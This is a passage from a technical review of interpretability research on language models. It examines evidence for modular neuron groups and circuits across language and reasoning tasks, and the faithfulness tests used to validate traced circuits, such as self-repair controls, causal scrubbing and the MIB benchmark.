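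The general proof does not apply when the map is restricted to linear functions, but researchers disagree about whether this is the right restriction. Sutter and colleagues cite work they regard as strong evidence of non-linear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known case of a causal variable taking a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model. A linear search might still miss non-linear modules. It can also fit noise when there are few examples. With 256 units, a linear read-out can reproduce any labels for up to 256 linearly independent activity patterns, so success on that few training examples is weak evidence of a module.

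### Which controls answer the objection

Saha and colleagues partly answer the objection by restricting the map and reporting the results for each kind of map. A rotation, which cannot stretch or shear the activity, is enough to give the tanh network's index of 0.37 for Anti and DM1. The result for motion and colour depends on a more flexible map, so it needs further controls.

For those networks, the researchers generated 100 random maps per trained map, with the same amounts of stretching but different orientations. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the trained maps. Shuffling the correct answers before training gave an index of 0.010. Flexibility alone therefore does not produce the dissociation. The separation also disappeared when the labels for content and style in Swin-Base were shuffled, and when the two properties to be separated were an image's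 exact content and its category, which cannot be independent.

These controls vary the map or the labels, but none replaces the trained network with an untrained one, although random weights exposed the problem in the work of both Makelov and Sutter. The omission matters most for the vision results. Even a network with random weights passes on information about colour and texture, so a linear map might separate style from content there too. If it did, the separation would come from the images rather than from anything the network had learned. For the recurrent networks, a researcher could leave the connections between units at fixed random values, train only the output weights, and repeat the ablations on any tasks the network learns.

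Another missing control is a test on tasks that were not used to find the subspaces. Saha and colleagues evaluated their ablations on new trials of the same two tasks, which rules out memorised trials but cannot show what function a subspace serves. Their 11-task networks would allow a stronger test. If the DM1 subspace is a module for comparing stimuli, ablating it should also impair DM2, which requires the same comparison on a different input channel, but not a task in which the network only reports the direction of a single stimulus. If ablation impaired only DM1, the subspace would be specific to that task rather than a general comparison module.

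## Evidence from tasks traced in large language models

The clearest double dissociations described so far come from small networks trained for the purpose. Han and colleagues found their four largely separate groups of neurons in six ordinary open language models, released in 2024 or 2025, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Other researchers who compared tasks in language models found less separation, or the same components involved in several tasks.

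### Forty-six tasks in six models

The 46 tasks cover four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate brain networks: 8 tasks for language, 20 for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 for physical reasoning and 9 for social reasoning. One physical task is to say whether an object floats or sinks, and one social task is to say how a person feels after a competition. Nobody has tested many of these tasks to see which brain network they engage, so the researchers describe their assignments of tasks to networks as hypotheses.

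Every problem has two versions that differ in one detail and call for different answers. For example, Ali feels joyful if he "just won the competition" and sad if he "just lost" it. The researchers used a task only in models that got both versions right at least 60% of the time (guessing would get 25%), and kept only the problems that the model solved. They then used attribution patching to score each MLP neuron by its estimated effect on the answer. For each task they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

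The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The ratio of same-domain to different-domain overlap was at least 3.5 in every model and did not grow with the model's size. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by their overlaps, the groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, so this result cannot show that the tasks naturally form four groups.

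To test the neurons' effects directly, the researchers swapped the activations of neurons selected for one task while the model performed another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains |
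|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language comes closest to a separate module, since swapping neurons from the other domains lowered accuracy on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. The three kinds of reasoning are less distinct. The averages in the table imply that formal and physical tasks overlap by at least 5%, more than half the overlap among the social tasks. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where swapping neurons from other domains lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, almost half the effect of swapping the social neurons, and neither ablation comparison was statistically significant.

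The average of 25.9 points also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks from the same domain. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be 19.1 points.

### How much two tasks share

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons. With 2,000 selected neurons per task, they would share about 460. Tasks in different domains would share about 120, far more than the handful expected for random selections. Any core of neurons used by all of a domain's tasks could on average contain no more than 23% of each task's selection.

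The ablations show that the shared neurons matter, because swapping one task's neurons disrupts other tasks in the domain. But Han and colleagues left out the effect of swapping a task's neurons on that same task, which would show how much of its mechanism other tasks share. A 26-point drop from swapping a related task's neurons would be most of the effect if swapping the task's own neurons caused a 30-point drop, but only about a third of it if that caused an 80-point drop.

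Swapping also makes the neurons look more necessary than they are, because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also set the selected neurons to their average activations, which only removes information. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain then fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning (32.9 with swapping), 6.2 for language (19.6), 1.9 for social reasoning (5.6) and 1.8 for physical reasoning (14.9). Accuracy still fell more within the domain than in other domains, where it dropped by only about 0.6 points. But the model lost less than two points on physical reasoning, so it must be able to do most of it without these neurons.

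The selection includes only 0.1% of the neurons, and the separation between domains weakens as researchers include more. With the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Han and colleagues point out that large selections from the same pool are bound to overlap. But random selections of this size would overlap by only about 3%, or by 5% if only half the neurons have the positive scores needed to qualify. Chance therefore explains at most about half the overlap across domains.

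Ablation effects in Qwen2.5-32B also became less specific as more neurons were swapped. Swapping the top 0.05% lowered performance by 15.0 points within domains and 1.2 points across them, while swapping the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The most influential neurons are fairly specialised, but the model also depends on a much larger set that serves several domains.

### Topic, ability and prompt format

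Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the selected neurons might reflect the topic of a problem rather than the reasoning it requires. Han and colleagues therefore also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, instead of their neurons. Every measure of prompt similarity gave an adjusted Rand index well below the 0.78 for neurons. The highest score, 0.39, came from SBERT, a network that represents the meaning of a sentence as a vector. Averaged word vectors reached 0.36, word counts 0.12, and Qwen2.5-32B's token embeddings 0.04.

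The researchers also estimated how much sharing a domain raises the overlap between two tasks when the similarity of their prompts is held constant. The increase was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the similarity measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT. Similarity in meaning, which SBERT measures, may therefore account for a good part of the grouping. Alternatively, SBERT may rate prompts as similar partly because they call for the same kind of reasoning, in which case the correction removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

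As another control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small. The model got both versions right in 77% of the language problems but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning problems, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, and the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. They conclude that the division among kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can solve the tasks.

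On their standardised measure, the effect in GPT-2 is 0.37, about half the lowest value among the large models (0.68), although they call it "an order of magnitude weaker" than in any large model. GPT-2 small also has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so each selection contains about 37, which makes the overlaps noisy. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better control, because it has the same number of neurons as the finished model.

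Prompt format could explain some of the grouping. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three social tasks show the model two solved examples before the question, while most other tasks have only brief instructions. Most formal tasks have numerical answers, so neurons that promote numbers could make up much of the formal group. Han and colleagues have some evidence against this, since arithmetic problems written in symbols and in words used the same neurons. A stricter test would put physical and social problems into the same template and require the same answers, such as "yes" and "no".

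### Effects without upstream causes

Han and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer and did not trace which upstream components pass the changed detail to them. Two neurons selected for arithmetic could receive the same digit through entirely different attention heads. The results are therefore evidence about which neurons help with the same tasks, but they do not test the third premise, that features with common causes share a function.

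The scores also cover only the last token of the prompt. In "The keys on the table", the model first has to process the plural at "keys", but the study scores neurons at "table". Neurons that process earlier words could be used in every domain without being selected for any of them. The study leaves out attention heads, so it does not show how information from earlier words reaches the last one.

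### Language units that every task needs

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a brain-imaging method that locates the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of invented words. They gave ten models 240 examples of each and ranked the units by how reliably their activations were higher for sentences. A unit here is a single number in the residual stream after a layer, not an MLP neuron.

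Ablating the top 0.125% of these units had a large effect on three language benchmarks (a standardised effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). With the top 1% ablated, Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With the same number of random units ablated, it completed the sentence normally.

The method was less successful for reasoning. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablation supported the existence of specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and specialised social units in four. Each story comparison used only ten examples of each kind, so some of the failures may come from the test rather than the models.

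AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot perform any task posed in words, whereas Han and colleagues found that language neurons hardly affected the other domains. The difference probably comes from the contrasts they used. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences against invented words, which identifies units that the model needs to process text at all. Han and colleagues compared "this" with "these", which identifies neurons that carry a single grammatical distinction, so a model without them can still reason about other things, such as whether a stone will sink.

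Han and colleagues give an example of this, asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model made grammatical errors but got the physics right when the top 5% of language neurons were set to zero, and it reached the wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences when the same was done to the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons. This is a good kind of test for the fourth premise because the question needs both abilities at once, but it is only one question in one model.

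Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest that AlKhamissi and colleagues may not have found a language system. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in their layer, and even small errors in these outliers can ruin a model's performance. A search for large differences in activation could select them by accident. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference by the unit's variability, so large activations alone would not raise a unit's rank. The selected units could still include outliers that respond slightly but reliably more to sentences, so ablating other units with equally large activations would be a better control than ablating random ones.

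Han and colleagues describe two later papers by Badr AlKhamissi and others, both from 2026. One found sets of neurons that respond to contrasts between kinds of reasoning, but did not measure how much the sets overlap or whether they affect the model's answers. The other built brain-like specialisation into a model made of separate expert sub-networks. This preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it easier to interpret and steer. The result shows that modules can be useful, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces them, because the researchers built them in.

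### Circuits for grammar and for using language

Hanna and colleagues tested the distinction between formal and functional competence drawn by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, while functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world. The main comparison covered five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks included matching a verb to its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks included recalling a country's capital and completing a sentence about two names, a task Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2.

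The circuits consist of connections between attention heads and entire MLP layers. For each task, the researchers ranked the connections by estimated effect and kept just enough to recover 85% of the model's performance while every other connection carried activations from the contrasting input. The circuits ranged from 0.7% of the model's connections for verb agreement to 3.0% for a task about the colours of objects.

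The median overlap between circuits was 15% for two formal tasks, 11% for two functional tasks, and 11% for a formal and a functional task. These figures give little support to the idea of a separate language system. Every circuit also included every MLP layer, and Hanna and colleagues call these shared layers an "MLP backbone". When the connections common to all circuits were excluded, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 11% to 10%.

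The tasks separated better when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. The median was 11% between formal tasks and 14% between functional tasks, but only 1% and 5% in the two directions between the types. Clustering the tasks on this measure put all the formal ones together. Even so, a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on a related task is far from being able to do it.

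Some of the highest overlaps were between tasks that shared a more specific step. The two-names task, the colour task and a task about which object is in which box overlapped by 27% on average, perhaps because all three require the model to track a described situation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had already found that the two-names and colour tasks share many mechanisms in GPT-2 medium (*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, 2023). They contrast simple heads used in many tasks, such as heads that detect repeated tokens, with specialised components such as neurons that respond to French. A model can therefore have specialised neurons and still rely on the same heads for different tasks.

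### Combining circuits

If circuits work as modules, it should be possible to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank tested this in *Circuit Compositions* (2024), using a much smaller transformer of 58 million parameters that they trained to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. For each operation, an algorithm learned which numbers produced by the attention and MLP components to keep and which to replace with averages.

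Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could "echo" a string (copy it and add its last symbol again). The two circuits combined did this with 78% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of some modularity. But both circuits are parts of a network that can echo, so adding any more of that network to either one might restore the ability. Adding an equally large random part of the network instead would test this.

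Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 20% to 30%. The largest circuit kept 39% of the network's activations, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 24%, so overlaps in this range are not necessarily evidence of reuse. The copying circuit is better evidence of reuse because it is the smallest and lies largely inside the others, and the circuits for echoing, repeating and swapping symbols can all copy a string too.

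The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting its symbols overlapped by 36% to 42%, but performed comparatively badly on other tasks. Performance scores can also be misleading. On the swapping task, the copying circuit scored 0.64 for similarity to the full model's output, but only 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying give different results. Mondorf and colleagues obtained different circuits when they replaced activations with zeros instead of averages.

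### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement between Han and Hanna probably comes from how many components they included. Han and colleagues kept the most influential 0.1% of neurons, without checking whether these were enough to perform the task. Hanna and colleagues kept adding connections until the circuit could nearly perform the task alone, which also brings in general-purpose components. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5%, their overlaps of 14.1% and 10.2% were close to the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the studies used different units and models, but both results suggest that specialised parts operate within a larger shared system.

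The choice of units also affects the result. A circuit that includes an entire MLP layer cannot show whether two tasks use different neurons in that layer, so the "MLP backbone" is compatible with specialised neurons. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller units, which they call neurons, and found low overlap for nearly all pairs of tasks, including pairs of formal tasks. But those units are the numbers that each component writes to the residual stream, whereas Han and colleagues traced hidden MLP neurons.

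The tasks within a domain were also more alike in Han and colleagues' study than in Hanna and colleagues'. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these", and eight of their twenty formal tasks are sums or products in symbols or words. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, a 2025 paper co-written by two of the same researchers, reports sharing that would raise the overlap among such language tasks. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks included ones as different as verb agreement and naming the category to which roses belong. Tasks that share a specific step should overlap whether or not the domain as a whole has a module.

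Larger models might also be more specialised. AlKhamissi and colleagues studied models with at most 13 billion parameters, as did Hanna and colleagues, whereas the smallest model that Han and colleagues studied had 24 billion. But that model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the same ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them (3.5), and a 32-billion-parameter model had the highest ratio (5.9). Applying one method to the same tasks in small and large models of a single family would separate the effect of size from the effects of method and task.

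## When a traced account is faithful

Hanna and colleagues judged their circuits by how much of the model's performance they recovered. This is the usual test of a traced account, but a circuit that passes can still omit parts the model uses, or be only one of several that pass equally well.

### Three requirements for a circuit

In their study of the two-names task, Wang and colleagues required a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. To define these terms, let $m(S)$ be the model's score when the components in a set $S$ run normally and all the others have their activations from a contrasting input. If $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ the empty set, the share of performance that a circuit $C$ recovers is

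$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model scores 3, the model with every component swapped scores −2, and the model with only the circuit running normally scores 2.4. The circuit then recovers $(2.4 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.88$ of the performance lost by swapping every component. The circuit is faithful if this share is close to 1.

A complete circuit also reacts to damage as the full model does. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

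$$m(C \setminus K) \approx m(N \setminus K).$$

If removing a set $K$ of the circuit's components lowers the model's score less than the circuit's, the circuit is incomplete because it lacks something that can perform $K$'s function. A circuit is minimal if, for every component $v$ in it, removing $v$ clearly changes the score once some subset $K$ of the other components has been removed. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can check completeness only on a sample of them.

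### Redundancy and self-repair

These definitions matter most when a network can get the right answer in more than one way. In the earlier example, the output is the larger of two signals, $a$ and $b$. Both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrasting one, so removing either signal alone leaves the output at 1 and reveals no cause.

The circuit $\{a\}$ recovers the full output, so it is perfectly faithful. It is not complete, because removing $a$ reduces the circuit's output to 0 while the network's stays at 1. The circuit $\{a, b\}$ is complete. It is also minimal, because the definition allows the researcher to remove $b$ first, and removing $a$ then reduces the output to 0, even though removing $a$ alone changes nothing. Starting from the contrasting input would also have revealed both causes, since restoring either signal raises the output from 0 to 1.

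Redundancy is harder to detect if the second component becomes active only when the first is missing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and others found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused a later layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later found this self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial, varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overcorrected.

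A small example shows how self-repair distorts tracing. Suppose a backup component computes $b = 1 - a$ and the output is $a + b$. On the clean input, $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0 and the output is 1. If the researcher sets $a$ to 0, $b$ rises to 1 and the output does not change. If the researcher also holds $b$ at its clean value of 0, the output falls to 0, which reveals that $a$ produced the original output.

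Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, applied this idea to the two-names task in GPT-2 small. When they patched groups of heads in the ordinary way, the backup heads had a larger effect (0.74) than the primary heads that normally copy the name (0.14). When they also held some downstream components at their clean values, averaging over different choices of components, the primary heads had the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60 for the backups). The score of 0.74 is surprising if the backups are inactive while the primary heads are active. The backups may already contribute a little, or the contrasting prompt may activate them.

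A researcher looking for the model's usual mechanism needs to hold downstream parts fixed, which shows what a component contributes in a normal run. Letting those parts respond instead shows whether the model can do without the component, which is what a developer who wants to remove an ability needs to know.

Self-repair can mislead a researcher about modules in two ways. First, if ablating an arithmetic group leaves arithmetic almost intact, the model may still normally use that group to add. Second, if the backup for arithmetic lies inside the grammar group, ablating only the grammar group will not harm arithmetic, so the two will look separate. Ablating both groups would reveal the dependence, because this would harm arithmetic much more than ablating the arithmetic group alone.

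### Damage to the target and to other tasks

A faithful circuit is sufficient for a task, at least approximately, but the model may not need it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measure what happens when they remove the circuit, a score they call "kill":

$$\mathrm{Kill}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} = 1 - f(N \setminus C).$$

The second form shows full dependence on a circuit only if the rest of the model recovers nothing. In the example with two equal signals, $\{a\}$ has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill score of 0.

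A large kill score could still come from damage to general-purpose parts. The researchers therefore subtract the average damage to a set $T$ of other tasks:

$$\mathrm{Net}(C) = \min\{1, \mathrm{Kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T}\max\{0, \mathrm{Kill}_j(C)\}.$$

Suppose removing one circuit destroys 90% of a model's performance on arithmetic, 10% on grammar and 30% on copying. Its net score is the arithmetic loss minus the average loss on the other two tasks, or $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. A second circuit whose removal destroys all of the arithmetic performance and 80% of the performance on each other task scores only 0.2, although both circuits might be equally faithful.

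Removing the arithmetic circuit and averaging the damage to other tasks comes closer to testing for modules than measuring faithfulness does, but it is only half of a double dissociation. The researcher also has to remove the circuits for the other tasks and check that arithmetic survives. The average can also hide a serious dependence. If removing a circuit cuts performance on one of four other tasks by 80% and doesn't affect the rest, the penalty is only 0.2.

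Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used removal effects to train a search algorithm. It draws sets of attention heads, measures the effect of patching each whole set, and makes the heads in effective sets more likely to appear in later draws. The sets start large, so the search can find heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink. On five tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers report higher kill and net scores than gradient-based methods, and scores at least as good as those from patching every head separately.

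### Swaps that should change nothing

A circuit is only a list of parts, but researchers usually also make claims about what each part does. Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test these claims. The method swaps activations inside the network in ways that should leave the output unchanged if the claims are right.

Suppose that, according to an account of verb agreement, a group of early neurons records whether the subject is plural, a late head moves this information to the end of the sentence, and nothing else affects the choice between "is" and "are". For the input "The keys to the cabinet", the researcher would:

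1. Give every component outside the account its activation from a randomly chosen sentence. The verb should stay the same, because these components are supposed to be irrelevant.
2. Give the early neurons their activations from another sentence with a plural subject, such as "The dogs by the gate". The verb should stay the same, because only the number of the subject is supposed to matter.
3. If the neurons reach the output by several paths, use a different plural sentence for each path. The mixture should make no difference.
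4. Repeat this for many inputs, and calculate how much of the model's performance survives, compared with a run in which every activation comes from a random sentence.

If performance falls, the account is missing something. For example, the late head may use the noun's identity as well as its number, in which case step 2 would disrupt the head.

Causal scrubbing detects when an account leaves out something important, but not when it treats an irrelevant detail as important. For example, an account might claim that the early neurons carry the exact noun when they carry only its number. To test this account, the researcher would swap activations only between sentences with the same noun. Those sentences also agree in number, so the output stays the same and the false account passes.

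The other difficulty is that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure impractical (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and information can pass through or around each of them. Even if the heads in each layer count as one component, there are $2^{24}$ paths, or about 17 million, at a single token position.

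### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search, adds swaps that should alter the output in the way that a proposed algorithm predicts.

The ordinary method of adding 36 and 59 sums the last digits to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens as $3 + 5 + 1 = 9$. If a researcher believes that a particular subspace holds the carry, they can test this by replacing the subspace's activity while the network adds 36 and 59. Using its activity from 41 + 22, which has no carry, should change the answer from 95 to 85. Using its activity from 27 + 48, which also carries 1, should leave the answer at 95. A subspace with no effect on the answer would pass the second test but fail the first.

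Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the interchange intervention accuracy for this variable. With distributed alignment search, interventions at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases, and the average over layers was 54%. In Gemma-2 2B, no method exceeded 44% in any layer. However, accuracy for the variable representing the answer to a multiple-choice question reached 97% to 100% in the best layers of both models.

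Either the methods failed to find the carry or these models do not add by carrying digits, as taught in school. The second explanation is plausible, since Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of a sum and works out its last digit along separate paths. If so, a researcher who assumed that every network that adds has a carry module would be looking for a part that does not exist.

### How the choice of test changes the verdict

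The share of performance that a circuit recovers depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with small changes to the method and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%.

Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead raised the score substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's connections only at the token positions where they were supposed to matter, and the median score went well above 100%. Using activations from single contrasting sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

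The score even depended on how it was averaged. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3.2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2.1/2.25$, or 93%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. On real prompts a few percentages were in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model has almost no preference. The average therefore doesn't show that the circuit and the model behave differently on many prompts.

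Some of these differences come from changes in the task rather than errors. Miller and colleagues note that setting components to zero tests whether the circuit produces a name at all, while replacing them with averages from similar sentences tests only whether it produces the right name. In a compiled network, one connection belonged to the correct circuit under the first method but not the second, because it carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. Researchers comparing the grammar and arithmetic circuits therefore need to use the same kind of ablation for both, or a difference in method may look like a difference in organisation.

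Later in 2024, Claudia Shi and others turned requirements like these into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits (*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*). The circuits that researchers had built into networks met the requirements, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. A circuit could fail a test and still be useful, since it could preserve the model's behaviour well while containing parts it did not need.

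Since then, researchers have applied several discovery methods to the same tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared a method that removes connections one at a time with a faster one that estimates their effects from integrated gradients. In the four larger of its five models, the first method's circuits retained 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the faster method retained only 2% to 15%. The faster method's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to become faithful. If a researcher used that method with a fixed size limit, the circuits for two tasks might look separate only because neither was large enough to do its task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) separates such effects by fixing the circuits that each method returns and changing only the score.

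### Several accounts of one network

In the example with two equal signals, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are both perfectly faithful circuits, although they share no components. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and others investigated how often this happens. They trained very small networks on logical functions of a few inputs, for which they could list every candidate explanation.

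No stage produced a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit allowed more than one interpretation of what its units computed. When the search started from algorithms instead, several algorithms matched the same network under causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different subspaces.

Two different accounts of a network can be equally faithful. Méloux and others suggest that this may not matter if an explanation is meant to predict and control the network, since both accounts can be equally useful. It matters more for the claim that a network is modular. If one faithful account assigns grammar and arithmetic to separate units, and another equally faithful account assigns both to the same units, neither justifies concluding that the network itself is divided that way.

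Stricter criteria can remove some of the competing accounts. Completeness rules out both $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ and leaves only $\{a, b\}$. Small logical networks may also be unusually hard cases, because a behaviour with few possible inputs gives researchers few chances to tell explanations apart. A language model has far more possible inputs, but it also has far more possible circuits, too many to list.

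### A shared benchmark

Differences in method also made it hard to tell whether techniques were improving. In 2025 Aaron Mueller and others released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which fixes the tasks, models, contrasting inputs and scoring method. It covers the two-names task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding variables such as the carry.

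For circuits, researchers submit a series $C_k$, where $k$ is the share of the network's connections that the circuit may contain. Two scores summarise the series:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out components that push the output away from the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero if every circuit behaves exactly like the full model.

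One gradient method scored 3.20 on CPR and 0.04 on CMD for the two-names task in Gemma-2. The two scores must come from different series of circuits, because a series that averages 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1. The same method can therefore produce circuits that resemble the model or circuits that exaggerate its behaviour, depending on how the researcher selects components. Only circuits that resemble the model are suitable evidence about how it is organised.

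The table gives CMD scores (lower is better) from the competition that Arad and colleagues organised in 2025. Three teams submitted eight circuit methods.

| Task and model | Random ranking | Simple gradient | Integrated gradients (inputs) | Best team entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Two names, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
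| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | none |

The methods did much better than chance, but Arad and colleagues found no clear best method because the ranking depended on the score. Combining several methods gave the best CPR results. Discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data improved the CMD results.

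Excellent scores on the simpler tasks are also less impressive than they look. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that both scores give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, although almost any ranking works once a circuit contains half the network. If a method's circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the connections and everything from 1% up, its CMD would be only about 0.01. This could explain how integrated gradients can do well on the benchmark yet produce poor small circuits. Small circuits matter most for finding modules, since large ones overlap by chance.

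*Matryoshka attribution* reports that its method, applied to connections, ranked first as of September 2026 on the official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that a single run of their algorithm beat that method's released circuits on CMD, kill and net, but they used the public test set, so their result does not establish a new official ranking.

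The results on locating variables are relevant to the choice of units. Distributed alignment search located a city's country, continent and language more accurately than methods that select sparse autoencoder features, which did no better than selecting individual dimensions of the activations. In Llama-3.1, a non-linear version of the search raised the average score for the country variable from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the model contains these variables, because a sufficiently flexible map can compute a variable even if the model doesn't.

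### Finding a fact and editing it

One way to test a traced location is to change something there. Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts to MLP layers in the middle of GPT-2 XL, and their method for editing facts changes weights in one of these layers. If facts are stored in the traced layers, edits should work best there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and others edited facts in different MLP layers and compared the success of each edit with the strength of the tracing effect at that layer. When the goal was to replace one fact with another, the tracing results did not indicate which layer to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where the tracing effect was weak. They also tried other goals, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. The tracing results were related to success for only one of these goals, and even then the choice of layer was a far better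 predictor.

The additive structure of the residual stream suggests that editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer had no part in recalling the original fact. Suppose the middle layers recall where the Space Needle is, giving "Seattle" a logit of 5 and "Paris" a logit of 2. A researcher could edit a much later layer to add 4 to the "Paris" logit whenever the subject is the Space Needle. "Paris" would then have a logit of 6, and the model would answer "Paris".

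Tracing can be defended even if the best place to edit a fact is not the place that tracing identifies. Restoring an activation shows where information about the fact passes during a run, while editing shows where new weights can override the result. The mismatch does not refute the claim that the middle layers recall facts, but it undermines the common argument that a successful edit confirms the location. Similarly, a developer who suppresses an ability by changing one group of neurons has not shown that the group is the module for that ability.

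### Selective features with little effect

The same caution applies to features. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) proposes a five-stage procedure: state in advance what would count as evidence, extract candidate features, test their effects by intervention, repeat the tests on different kinds of input, and measure how well the features work in a practical application such as monitoring.

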